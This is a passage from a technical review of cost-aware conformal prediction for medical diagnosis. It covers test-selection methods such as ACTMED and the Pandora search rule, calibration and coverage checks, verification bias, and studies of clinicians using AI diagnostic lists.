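A greedy rule, which looks only one test ahead, can also miss useful combinations. Two tests may settle a diagnosis together although neither gives any information alone. The greedy rule then stops because neither test is worth its cost by itself, while a full policy would include both. Bingham found combinations in the hospital data, such as troponin with cortisol, that were more informative than the tests' separate values suggest.

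Another option is to choose tests by how much they shrink the prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) compared this with the information measure by ranking features on one half of the data and testing the ranking on the other. Choosing by set size gave the smallest sets, partly because the method selects for small sets. The study doesn't present it as a competitive method, but it would suit a clinic that pays for a test for every diagnosis in the set.

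### Language models that choose tests

Calculating a test's expected gain requires knowing how likely each result is. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use a language model to estimate these probabilities in a system called ACTMED.

1. The model estimates the patient's probability of a disease.
2. For each available test, it generates plausible results for this patient.
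3. It estimates the probability of disease again for each imagined result.
4. The system recommends the test with the largest expected change in probability relative to its cost.
5. A clinician reviews the recommendation and orders a test, and the real result goes into the patient's record.

Testing stops when no remaining test is likely to move the probability far enough towards 50%, the point at which the diagnosis would change.

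ACTMED uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a test result changes the probability of a disease. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer it to a drop in entropy because a useful test can increase uncertainty. If a result raises the probability of a disease from 2% to 50%, the doctor is less certain but has learned something important. The two measures are equal on average if the probabilities after the imagined results average out to the current one. They differ in ACTMED because a language model's estimates need not average out this way.

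The researchers tested ACTMED on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, with at most three tests per patient. For hepatitis and diabetes, it was more accurate than the same model when that model picked tests by itself or was given every result. With the strictest requirement for ordering another test, the version based on GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.04 tests for kidney disease, 1.69 for diabetes and 2.27 for hepatitis. Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of the system's decisions and found 94.5% of them reasonable.

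These experiments gave every test the same cost, so they don't evaluate how the method handles price differences. The formula divides by the logarithm of the price, so a $1,000 test counts as only three times as expensive as a $10 one. With prices in cents, the ratio is 1.7, so the ranking of tests can change with the currency unit. ACTMED also considers one disease at a time, so a patient with six candidate diagnoses would need six separate analyses.

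In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose tests for a language model that also reads images. They rewarded the controller when a result moved the true diagnosis up the model's ranking, and subtracted a charge for the test. In 175 cases, the model was right with the evidence the controller had selected but wrong with all the evidence. It diagnosed one ophthalmology patient correctly after $120 of tests but incorrectly after $570 of tests.

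The savings may not carry over to a clinic, because a doctor can't see a test's result before ordering it. The main version decided whether another test was worth its cost by giving the model the actual result and measuring how much its confidence changed. A fallback that used only the model's written reasoning performed worse. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's stated confidences are not calibrated, so a confidence of 85% does not mean it is right 85% of the time.

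### Checking candidates in order of probability over cost

A simpler rule applies when each candidate has its own test and that test is definitive. The doctor tests the candidates one by one, starting with the highest ratio of probability to cost, and stops on finding the true diagnosis. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, derive the rule by comparing two neighbouring candidates. Testing $k$ before $j$ has an expected cost of $c_k+(1-p_k)c_j$, because the second test is necessary only if the first is negative. The reverse order costs $c_j+(1-p_j)c_k$. The first is cheaper when

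$$\frac{p_k}{c_k}>\frac{p_j}{c_j}.$$

The chest-pain patient had a 0.17 probability of embolism, which a $500 scan could check, and a 0.25 probability of reflux, which a $1,500 endoscopy could check. Starting with the scan costs 500 + 0.83 × 1,500 = $1,745 on average, while starting with the endoscopy costs 1,500 + 0.75 × 500 = $1,875.

Economists call this a Pandora problem, after Martin Weitzman's 1979 work on the order in which to open boxes with unknown contents. The mathematician David Blackwell apparently knew the best order by 1964. Flores and colleagues found no earlier use of it in the literature on clinical decisions, which mostly concerns several tests for a single disease.

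The search rule uses the same ratio as the cost-ratio rule, but it puts diagnoses with a low ratio last instead of leaving them off the list. In the two-type clinic, the cheapest lists that met the target never included embolism. Under the search rule, type A patients are tested for reflux, then anxiety, then embolism. Everyone has the first test, 30% need the second and 20% need the third, so the mean cost is 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.3 units. For type B patients, it is 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.45 units. The average across the two types is 1.875 units, less than the 2.0 units for ordering every test on the cost-ratio lists, and the search finds every embolism.

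Testing in stages can therefore make it much cheaper to avoid missing a disease that requires an expensive test. If the clinic stopped after the two cheap tests, it would spend 1.25 units per patient and find no embolisms. Continuing to the scan would cost another 625 units per 1,000 patients and find 125 embolisms, at 5 units each. When all tests were ordered at once, each extra case cost between 15 and 100 units.

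This result depends on assumptions that rarely hold in a hospital. The patient must have exactly one of the candidate diseases, and every test must always be right. A false positive for reflux would end the search with the embolism undetected. Waiting must also be harmless, but embolism patients would get their scan last, and a patient with aortic dissection could die while waiting. Each disease must also have its own test, so the rule doesn't handle a chest CT that checks for two. Flores and colleagues show that an adjusted cost for each candidate can account for imperfect tests and treatment costs while keeping the same kind of ordering, but tests that inform several diagnoses may not fit.

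The paper's price table, based on Medicare rates, shows how the rule treats a dangerous disease. The work-up for melanoma costs $383.77, while a benign skin lesion needs only a $75.15 specialist visit. Melanoma must therefore be more than five times as probable as the benign lesion to be checked first. A patient with a 50% probability of melanoma and a 10% probability of a benign lesion would be checked for the benign lesion first.

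Flores and colleagues mainly used the rule to compare models. They simulated the search with 597 image classifiers on skin and retina pictures and ranked the classifiers by the resulting cost. A score derived from the search rule correlated with that ranking slightly better than log loss, a standard measure of probability estimates, did (0.86 against 0.84 for skin, and 0.90 against 0.88 for the retina). This supports using the score to pick a model for such a search, but it isn't evidence that doctors should search in this order, because the simulation assumed that they do.

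### Combining test selection with a guarantee

None of the methods for choosing tests guarantees coverage. Diagnostic policies, information gain, ACTMED, ActiveMedAgent and the search rule all rely on estimated probabilities, so, like the testing threshold, they can fail when the model is wrong. The Bonferroni split and COINS guarantee any-stage coverage but don't choose which tests to run.

Li and colleagues offer a partial combination for work-ups in which the first results determine the next test. The designer fixes a selection rule in advance, such as ordering a CT scan for patients with low blood oxygen and an endoscopy for the rest. The system applies the same rule to the calibration patients and divides the stage-two exclusions among the branches in proportion to their size, so with two exclusions and two equal branches, each branch gets one. The rule could come from any of the selection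 methods, as long as the designer fixes it without using the calibration patients. Li and colleagues take the rule as given and leave learning it to future work. The calibration patients also need results for the tests that the rule selects, and hospital records often lack them because doctors chose the tests. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem.

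*Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), a study of defects in semiconductor wafers, combines a learned selection method with a weaker guarantee. The system takes measurements until its prediction set is small enough. To calibrate it, the researchers fix the selection method and a preliminary set of cut-offs, run every calibration wafer through the process, and record each score at the point where testing stops. These scores are exchangeable even though the wafers stop at different stages, so ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the final set, though not for the sets reported along the way.

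The calibration also produces refined cut-offs, but using them to decide when to stop testing would void the exact guarantee, because new cases would then stop at different points from the calibration cases. For the same reason, a hospital would need to recalibrate each time it changed its stopping rule to save tests.

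## Checking the coverage before the system is used

A hospital can calibrate a system correctly and still get poor coverage for its own patients. The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and patients, and it assumes that future patients are like the calibration patients. The table gives seven checks for a hospital to make before doctors see any lists.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
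|---|---|
| Number of calibration patients | An unlucky calibration set puts coverage well below the target |
| Coverage by length of list | Short lists omit the true diagnosis too often |
| Coverage and list length by patient group | The lists serve one group worse than another |
| Coverage by tests already done | Patients with few results have lower coverage |
| How past patients got their diagnoses | The calibration patients were easier to diagnose than the rest |
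| Comparison with several experts | The reference diagnosis is doubtful, or the lists include diagnoses no expert chose |
| Coverage in the new hospital or season | The old cut-off no longer fits |

### Enough calibration patients

If a hospital calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for years, the share of lists that contain the true diagnosis, or coverage, will settle at a value that depends on which patients were in the calibration set. Replacing each calibration score with its percentile among the scores of all future patients shows how much this value can vary. For independent patients from one population, these percentiles behave like uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. With 99 patients and an alpha of 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, so coverage behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers. It therefore has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and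 a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | Under 0.01% |

Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual coverage guarantee applies to a clinic that recalibrates with fresh patients before each round of use, which is not feasible in practice. They tested the effect of calibrating only once, using microscope images of colon tissue and a 90% coverage target. Of the calibration sets with ten images, 19% gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that theory predicts. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

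They recommend a less familiar guarantee that applies to a single calibration set. With $n$ calibration patients, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\,\alpha+\epsilon)\le\lfloor\alpha(n+1)-1\rfloor\big).$$

With 99 calibration patients, an alpha of 0.10 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, $\delta$ is 6%, so the hospital can be 94% confident that coverage is at least 85%. Kladny and colleagues consider this guarantee informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for overall coverage, since 200 patients are enough for 98% confidence in the same minimum coverage. The criticism is stronger for rare diseases that have their own cut-offs.

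A hospital that wants to be confident of 90% coverage has to use a higher cut-off. With 99 patients, it could take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Coverage would then be at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets, but it would average 95%, so the lists would be longer and lead to more tests.

The hospital should also measure coverage on patients it did not use for training or calibration. With 500 such patients and true coverage of 90%, the sampling error in this measurement will usually be less than 2.6 percentage points.

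### Coverage of short lists

Short lists can have coverage below the target, as with the greedy lists of skin conditions. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) raises this as a concern if a clinic calls in a human expert only for long lists.

Tuning a system to give small sets can leave coverage low for some images even when overall coverage meets the target. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) used regularized adaptive prediction sets, the method that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues extended with a cost penalty. The system had to identify which of 11 organs each abdominal CT image in the OrganAMNIST collection showed, with a coverage target of 90%. With the length penalty that gave the smallest sets, overall coverage was 93.2%. But the system returned more than one organ for only 10 of 17,778 test images,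 and coverage for those ten was 60%.

Ten images are too few to show how bad the problem is, because a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true coverage from 26% to 88%. The single-organ answers are more worrying, because about 1,200 images got only one organ, which was wrong, with no sign of uncertainty.

Octadion and colleagues then grouped images by list length and chose the penalty that kept coverage in the worst group closest to 90%. With this penalty, the system returned several organs for 7% of images, and coverage was at least 94% in every group. The number of single wrong answers fell to about 690. In follow-up experiments with different settings, this rule always chose a penalty of zero, which means long lists were not penalized at all. A designer who picks $\lambda$ only for the lowest test cost could repeat the mistake made in the original tuning. The remedy has no guarantee,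 and in a second experiment, on colon tissue, coverage in the worst group was 88%. Both experiments used tiny images, and the labels were organs and tissue types rather than diagnoses.

A clinic that plans to act on a particular kind of list can calibrate for that situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that computes the cut-off using only the scores of cases that meet the same selection rule. For example, a clinic that wants to discharge patients with a single harmless diagnosis would use only the calibration patients whom the rule would have discharged. The drawback is that this leaves fewer patients for calibration.

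### Coverage in different patient groups

Separate cut-offs can also equalize coverage between groups of patients. Lu and colleagues tried this on photographs of 114 skin conditions, with a separate cut-off for each of six skin types from light to dark. With a 90% target and the adaptive score, their measure of the coverage gap between skin types fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while the corresponding gap in list length rose from 3.5 to 9.7 conditions. Patients with the lightest and darkest skin got longer lists. One likely reason for the long lists for the darkest skin type is that it made up only about 4% of the photographs.

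Equal coverage can therefore mean that patients in one group have more tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Procedure* (2026) that fairness depends on whether prediction sets help people make correct decisions equally often in each group. They reanalysed earlier trials by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, in which people used prediction sets to identify occupations or emotions. The table shows how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer in the group that benefited most than in the group that benefited least.

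| Task | Groups compared | One shared cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 26% | 51% |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 12% | 33% |
| Emotion from speech | Gender | 1% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models to test five methods on four tasks. More equal benefit went with more equal list lengths but less equal coverage, so they recommend that designers prioritize equal list lengths.

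That advice may be wrong for dangerous diseases. The trials counted every wrong answer equally, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A designer could equalize list lengths by shortening the lists of the group that is harder to diagnose, which would miss more cancers in that group. The language models reproduced which method was less fair but not by how much, giving 79% instead of 28% for the speech task with separate cut-offs. A clinic should probably set a minimum coverage for each group first, then compare list lengths and the tests that follow. If one group's lists are much longer, more training data from that group would help more than a different cut-off.

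Some published fairness checks do not report coverage for each group. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) reported the length of skin-lesion prediction sets by age and sex. They also reported how often the true diagnosis was among the two most probable ones. Neither result shows whether the sets meet an 80% coverage target for older women, for example.

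### Patients who have had different tests

Chest-pain patients may arrive with or without a troponin result. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves that overall coverage holds regardless of why results are missing or how the system fills them in. But coverage can differ depending on which results are missing. For example, a system meets its 90% target overall if coverage is 96% for the half of patients with a troponin result and 84% for the half without one.

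The survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a way to correct for missing test results by hiding, in the calibration records, any result the new patient lacks. If the new patient has no troponin result, the system hides troponin in those records, computes new scores and sets a new cut-off. This works best when results are missing by chance. Doctors order troponin for patients they suspect of having a heart problem, so hiding the result doesn't make those patients similar to people who never needed the test.

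*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles such differences by weighting calibration patients differently. Its guarantee weakens if the weights are poorly estimated, but coverage stayed close to the target in its experiments.

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* studied Parkinson-like disorders using records in which the median participant was missing 75.6% of the possible entries. Nobody knew why the entries were missing, so the researchers built 21 scenarios. The main one combined two classifiers. The other 20 used a different model with different assumptions about the missing entries, and 16 of them also allowed for missing diagnoses. Each scenario had its own cut-offs and produced its own list.

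The safest rule kept every diagnosis that appeared on at least one of the 21 lists. A second rule combined the 21 scores for each diagnosis before calibration. A third rule started with the second rule's lists and added diagnoses when this lowered an estimated cost.

| Rule | Overall coverage | Coverage of healthy participants | Mean length, out of 3 | Lists with all three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
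| Main model only | 93.4% | 93.3% | 1.85 | 14% |
| Any of the 21 lists | About 99% | Not published | 2.29 | 32% |
| Combined scores | 90.1% | 88.9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Combined scores, enlarged by cost | 98.8% | 90.7% | 2.04 | 22% |

The cost function added a penalty for the length of the list, which was 0, 0.5 or 1 for one, two or three categories, to a penalty for leaving out the true category. The second penalty was 6 for calling a patient with an atypical disorder healthy and 1 for calling a healthy person a Parkinson's patient. Test prices were not included. The system calculated the expected total penalty of each list under all 21 scenarios and chose the list with the lowest worst-case value.

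These penalties make it easy for the system to omit "healthy". Adding it to a list with both disease categories increases the length penalty by 0.5 and reduces the expected penalty for omission by the probability that the person is healthy. The system therefore adds it only if that probability exceeds 50% in at least one scenario. Overall coverage was 90.7%, but among the quarter of records with the least information, coverage of healthy participants was only 81%, against a target of 90%.

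The rule that included every diagnosis appearing in any of the 21 lists covered every healthy participant in that quarter, but 96.5% of the resulting lists there contained all three categories. Such a list reflects the missing information but doesn't narrow down the diagnosis. Letting the main model use assessments that require additional resources barely shortened its lists, from an average of 1.846 categories to 1.843. Many participants never had those assessments, so this result doesn't show that the assessments are useless.

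### Patients who never got a confirmed diagnosis

Calibration requires patients with known diagnoses, but doctors order expensive tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Bayesian ROC surface estimation under verification bias* (2018) describes this as a situation where only a fraction of patients have an observed disease status.

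Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have a pulmonary embolism. Sixty have typical symptoms, and 90% of them get a scan. The other 40 have atypical symptoms, and only 25% of them get one. The hospital therefore has 64 confirmed cases, and it calibrates embolism separately with a 90% target. The cut-off is the 59th smallest score, because 65 × 0.90 is 58.5, which rounds up to 59. If typical patients have the lowest scores, the results are as follows.

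| Symptoms | Patients with embolism | Confirmed by a scan | Confirmed patients with embolism on the list | All patients with embolism on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Atypical | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **64** | **59 (92%)** | **80 (80%)** |

The hospital believes that coverage is 92%, but it is 80%. Testing the system on other confirmed patients would not reveal the error, because doctors selected those patients for scans in the same way. The cost-ratio rule could increase the error. If the system leaves embolism off the lists of atypical patients, fewer of them will have a scan, and the next calibration set will include even fewer of them.

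The standard correction weights each confirmed patient by 1 divided by their probability of getting a scan. Typical patients then count as 1.11 people each and atypical ones as 4, which restores the original mix of 60 typical and 40 atypical patients. If we ignore a small-sample adjustment, the cut-off must then include eight of the ten atypical patients, and true coverage rises to 92%.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimated probability of a scan. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) notes that this kind of weighting can miss its target if the model of who gets a diagnosis is wrong. It also describes a doubly robust method that tolerates errors better by using a second model to predict the missing scores. Both methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to scan and the diagnosis. If doctors scanned patients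 because they looked ill but didn't record this, the correction will be incomplete. Weighting also can't correct for a type of patient who never gets a scan.

The Parkinson's study also used such weights, with a maximum of 20, to train the model in some scenarios. It still set the cut-offs using unweighted patients, so the weights did not correct the calibration itself.

*Conditional Predictive Inference for Missing Outcomes* (2024) builds prediction sets specifically for people whose outcomes are missing. The method requires that people with the same recorded characteristics be exchangeable, whether or not their outcome is known. Calibrating without any known diagnoses is much less reliable. In an example using people's height and weight, *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) reached 86.8% coverage against a 95% target, compared with 95.1% when the true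 classes were known.

A better solution is to get more diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) shows that checking a carefully chosen subset of candidates is enough to find the exact cut-off. But a hospital can't scan a patient who went home a year ago, so it would need a new study that either scans a random sample of low-suspicion patients or follows everyone for a few months and records any embolism that appears. Follow-up spares patients the scan, but it can miss small clots that cause no further symptoms.

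### Comparing the lists with several experts

A recorded diagnosis may be wrong or disputed. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with the opinions of four experts. The test set contained 438 small images from cervical smears of women at a hospital in rural Kenya, and the possible labels were normal, low-grade change, high-grade change and artefact. The experts' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

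With a target of 95%, the sets included the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of images, depending on the model and the score. On average, however, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were labels no expert had chosen. The sets also omitted 21% to 32% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen. Across all settings, a set matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of images.

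Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overestimates performance and that extra labels can mislead doctors. An exact match is a harsh standard, because conformal prediction is designed to include one true label, not to reproduce a disagreement. But the extra labels matter when each one could lead to a test. For example, if a list for a normal smear includes high-grade change, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy.

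The experts' majority label can also be wrong, since all four could miss the same lesion. A biopsy would be a better reference. The researchers also excluded images on which no two experts agreed, which probably made the task easier. A hospital could use a similar comparison to find suspicious lists and then check them against biopsies or follow-up.

Wrong labels in the calibration set can also distort the cut-off. Random errors usually raise it and make the lists longer than necessary, because the model gives most wrong labels a low probability. Systematic errors can lower it. If doctors often record dissection as a heart attack, a system that makes the same mistake will appear to have good coverage. *Conformal Prediction* mentions a method that adjusts for mislabelled cases, but the method requires an accurate description of the errors.

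### A different hospital or season

A system that passes all these checks in one hospital can fail in another, or in the same hospital a few months later. Suppose coverage is 72% for a clinic's patients with pneumonia and 92% for everyone else. If 10% of patients have pneumonia in summer, overall coverage is 90%. If 40% have it in winter, overall coverage falls to 84%, although the model, the cut-off and the diseases are unchanged.

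When only the mix of diseases changes, weighting can correct the cut-off without data from new patients. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) gives each disease a weight, such as its expected share of patients in winter, and divides that weight equally among the calibration patients with the disease. The guarantee requires lowering alpha by the largest weight of any single patient. For example, 100 pneumonia patients sharing a weight of 0.40 count for 0.004 each, and two dissection patients sharing a weight of 0.01 count for 0.005 each. If no patient has a larger weight, alpha falls from 0.10 to 0.095.

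A disease with no calibration patients still keeps its weight, and the method treats its scores as infinitely high. If the total weight of such diseases exceeds alpha, every list will contain every diagnosis. Weighting also requires a good forecast of the disease mix, which is hard to make in an unusual flu season.

Setting a separate cut-off for each disease removes the need to forecast how common each one will be. If pneumonia looks the same in winter as in summer, its coverage stays at 90% however common it becomes. If the same is true of every disease and each has a 90% target, overall coverage also stays at 90% for any mix of diseases. This is another reason to calibrate common diseases separately.

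In the cervical study, high-grade lesions made up 3.6% of the calibration images but 8.9% of the test images. With the simplest score, coverage was 89% to 93%, below the 95% target. The shortfall may be due to this change in mix, differences between the slides, or both.

Neither solution works if the disease looks different in the new setting. A new scanner may produce sharper images, or a hospital may use a troponin test with a different scale. The hospital then has to recalibrate using its own patients with confirmed diagnoses. About 200 such patients would give reasonable confidence in overall coverage. If the new lists are too long to be useful, the hospital needs to retrain the model.

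Long lists are also an unreliable sign that the patients or images have changed. Hagos and colleagues tested their cervical models on noisy images and then on images of bone marrow, which none of the diagnostic labels fit. In each test, only one of the three models produced clearly longer lists, a different one each time. A hospital therefore can't assume that the system will flag unfamiliar patients, and has to compare the lists with confirmed diagnoses before the system is used and regularly afterwards.

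## Showing the set to a clinician

A system can pass every check on its coverage and still not help patients, because a doctor decides what to do with the prediction set. Several experiments have tested whether people make better choices when they see one, but few of the participants were clinicians.

### Do people decide better with a set?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with preregistered main comparisons. In the trial, 450 paid members of the public each did one of three labelling tasks. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers gave the conformal sets the same miss rate as the three-label lists, so that any difference between them would not come from coverage.

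| Task | Possible labels | Model's first guess correct | Mean length of conformal set | p-value, conformal set against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.01 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Types of names in Wikipedia sentences | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.0008 |

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels or no help. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets were shorter, and their length indicated how sure the model was. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently save time.

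The gains look smaller next to the model's own accuracy. Its first guess in the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true of the task with names, although people beat the model on photographs. The sets also tended to make people worse at recognizing objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries. If doctors react the same way, they could miss a disease they would have thought of alone because the list omits it.

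In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of prediction sets depends on the image. Each participant in their online experiment labelled 16 images, four that resembled the model's training data and 12 that were artificially distorted. Participants saw no prediction, the model's first guess, its ten most probable labels, or a conformal set. On easy images, people with sets did no better than people with the other predictions, and sometimes did worse. Sets helped most on the distorted images, especially when the sets were short.

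A clinic would therefore want to show sets mainly for patients who differ from those in the model's training data, but it may not know which patients these are. The size of the set doesn't reliably identify them, as Hagos and colleagues found in their study of cervical smears.

Only one published experiment appears to have shown prediction sets to clinicians. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) had 62 cardiologists read electrocardiograms. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis for each case, and the other saw a set of possible diagnoses. The group with sets was more accurate. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with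 single suggestions.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which researchers simulate the system's behaviour instead of running it live. The study also compared sets with single suggestions, so it does not show how either group would have done without help. No trial seems to have used conformal sets in the care of real patients, or tested lists that take the cost of tests into account.

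### AI suggestions during a consultation

The closest clinical evidence comes from studies of other AI systems that suggest diagnoses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

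| Outcome, adjusted for doctor and case | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Correct diagnosis first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

The first row is the most relevant because it measures the coverage of the doctor's own list. The improvement in that row was statistically significant, but the differences in the other two were not. The third row suggests that doctors sometimes adopted wrong suggestions, although the estimate is imprecise. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

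AI assistance raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Some of this contrast is probably an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They called a case hard if doctors without AI had often missed it in the same experiment, and each case had only about three consultations without AI. A case that three doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and the AI group would look better by comparison.

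The doctors without AI also had no reference materials, which makes the Spanish assistant look more useful than it would in an ordinary clinic. The assistant's manufacturer is also listed among the study authors' affiliations. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 50 clinicians in which the comparison group could use conventional resources. The clinicians gained little from GPT-4. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with it and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the comparison group.

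### Agreement with a list is not accuracy

The largest study in the review included 102,059 virtual primary-care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of them, and the first diagnosis on the list in 60.9%. The 84.2% measures agreement with the lists rather than their coverage, because the clinicians had access to the list before they decided and no independent test established what the patients had.

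Suppose the lists omit the true diagnosis for 200 of 1,000 patients. The doctors choose correctly from the list for the other 800, but they also choose a wrong diagnosis from the list for 100 of the 200. The doctor's diagnosis is then on the list for 90% of patients (agreement), while the true diagnosis is on the list for 80% (coverage). Agreement rises as doctors trust the lists more, whether or not that trust is justified.

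If a hospital recalibrates the system using diagnoses from doctors who saw its lists, some of the system's mistakes will count as correct predictions, and the new cut-off can be too low.

### Effects on test ordering

The cost calculations so far depend on the assumption that a shorter or cheaper list leads to fewer or cheaper tests. Ba Srada and colleagues found no study showing that AI reduced unnecessary referrals, and one in which it increased testing. In an online experiment with 121 clinicians, an AI system predicted strep throat better than the Centor score, a familiar checklist. Yet clinicians requested more confirmatory tests for patients with negative results when they used the AI. The average testing rate was 0.30 with the checklist, and 0.45 or 0.51 with the AI, depending on how it explained its prediction. The clinicians trusted the AI less than the checklist, so they may have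 ordered the tests to check its advice.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors in Türkiye to read 20 chest X-rays. Half of the patients had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The doctors looked at each X-ray first without AI and then with the AI's marks, and said whether they would order a chest CT. The share of cases in which they would order one rose from 8.1% without AI to 26.7% with it. The increase was 31.6 percentage points among patients with a collapsed lung and 5.7 points among the others.

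Cırıl and colleagues conclude that AI directs scans to the patients who need them, but that depends on half of the patients having the condition. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients in an emergency department have a collapsed lung. If scan rates rose by the same amounts, about 6 of those 20 would get an extra scan, and so would 56 of the other 980, so about nine in ten extra scans would be for patients without a collapsed lung. The extra scans would not save money, but they might still be worthwhile because the AI helped doctors find subtle cases they had missed.

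The size of the increase is uncertain. Before seeing the AI's marks, doctors who were sure of a collapsed lung could not also say they wanted a scan, so the researchers counted them as not ordering one. This makes the increase look larger, particularly among patients who had the condition. About 30% of the before-and-after answers were logically inconsistent. The researchers also used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so the study doesn't show how many scans the AI's mistakes would cause.

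A hospital should track the tests that doctors order after seeing a list, because the total cost of the tests on the list is only a prediction of what those orders will cost.

### Hidden predictions and explanations

A cost-aware list hides some of the model's predictions, and hiding a prediction can affect a doctor's decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They had 259 clinicians assess hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and an AI model scored each condition separately. The researchers selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and those 28 were right 10% of the time on average. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

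Clinicians were right about these conditions 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the bad predictions and 64% when the system hid them. Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the system's message as a sign that the disease was unlikely.

If clinicians miss more disease when a system openly declines to comment, they may also miss it when a cost-aware list leaves out a diagnosis without telling them. The study didn't test silent omissions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

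Adding an explanation may not help either. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* from August 2026, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. Primary-care clinicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs with several kinds of AI support. They did best with the model's prediction alone, and of the explanations, those written by a language model helped them least. People without medical training, who judged whether moles were cancerous, tended to accept the AI's advice even when it was wrong, and written explanations made them more likely to do so.

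Folgado and colleagues found the opposite for their cardiologists, who were more accurate when the advice came with a written explanation of the case. The explanations may have been better, or specialists may be better able to judge them. Results for wrong advice also differed. Xu's clinicians usually recognized it, while Jabbour's lost ten percentage points of accuracy. A hospital can't assume that its doctors' training will enable them to catch the system's mistakes.

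### Why the list does not determine the decision

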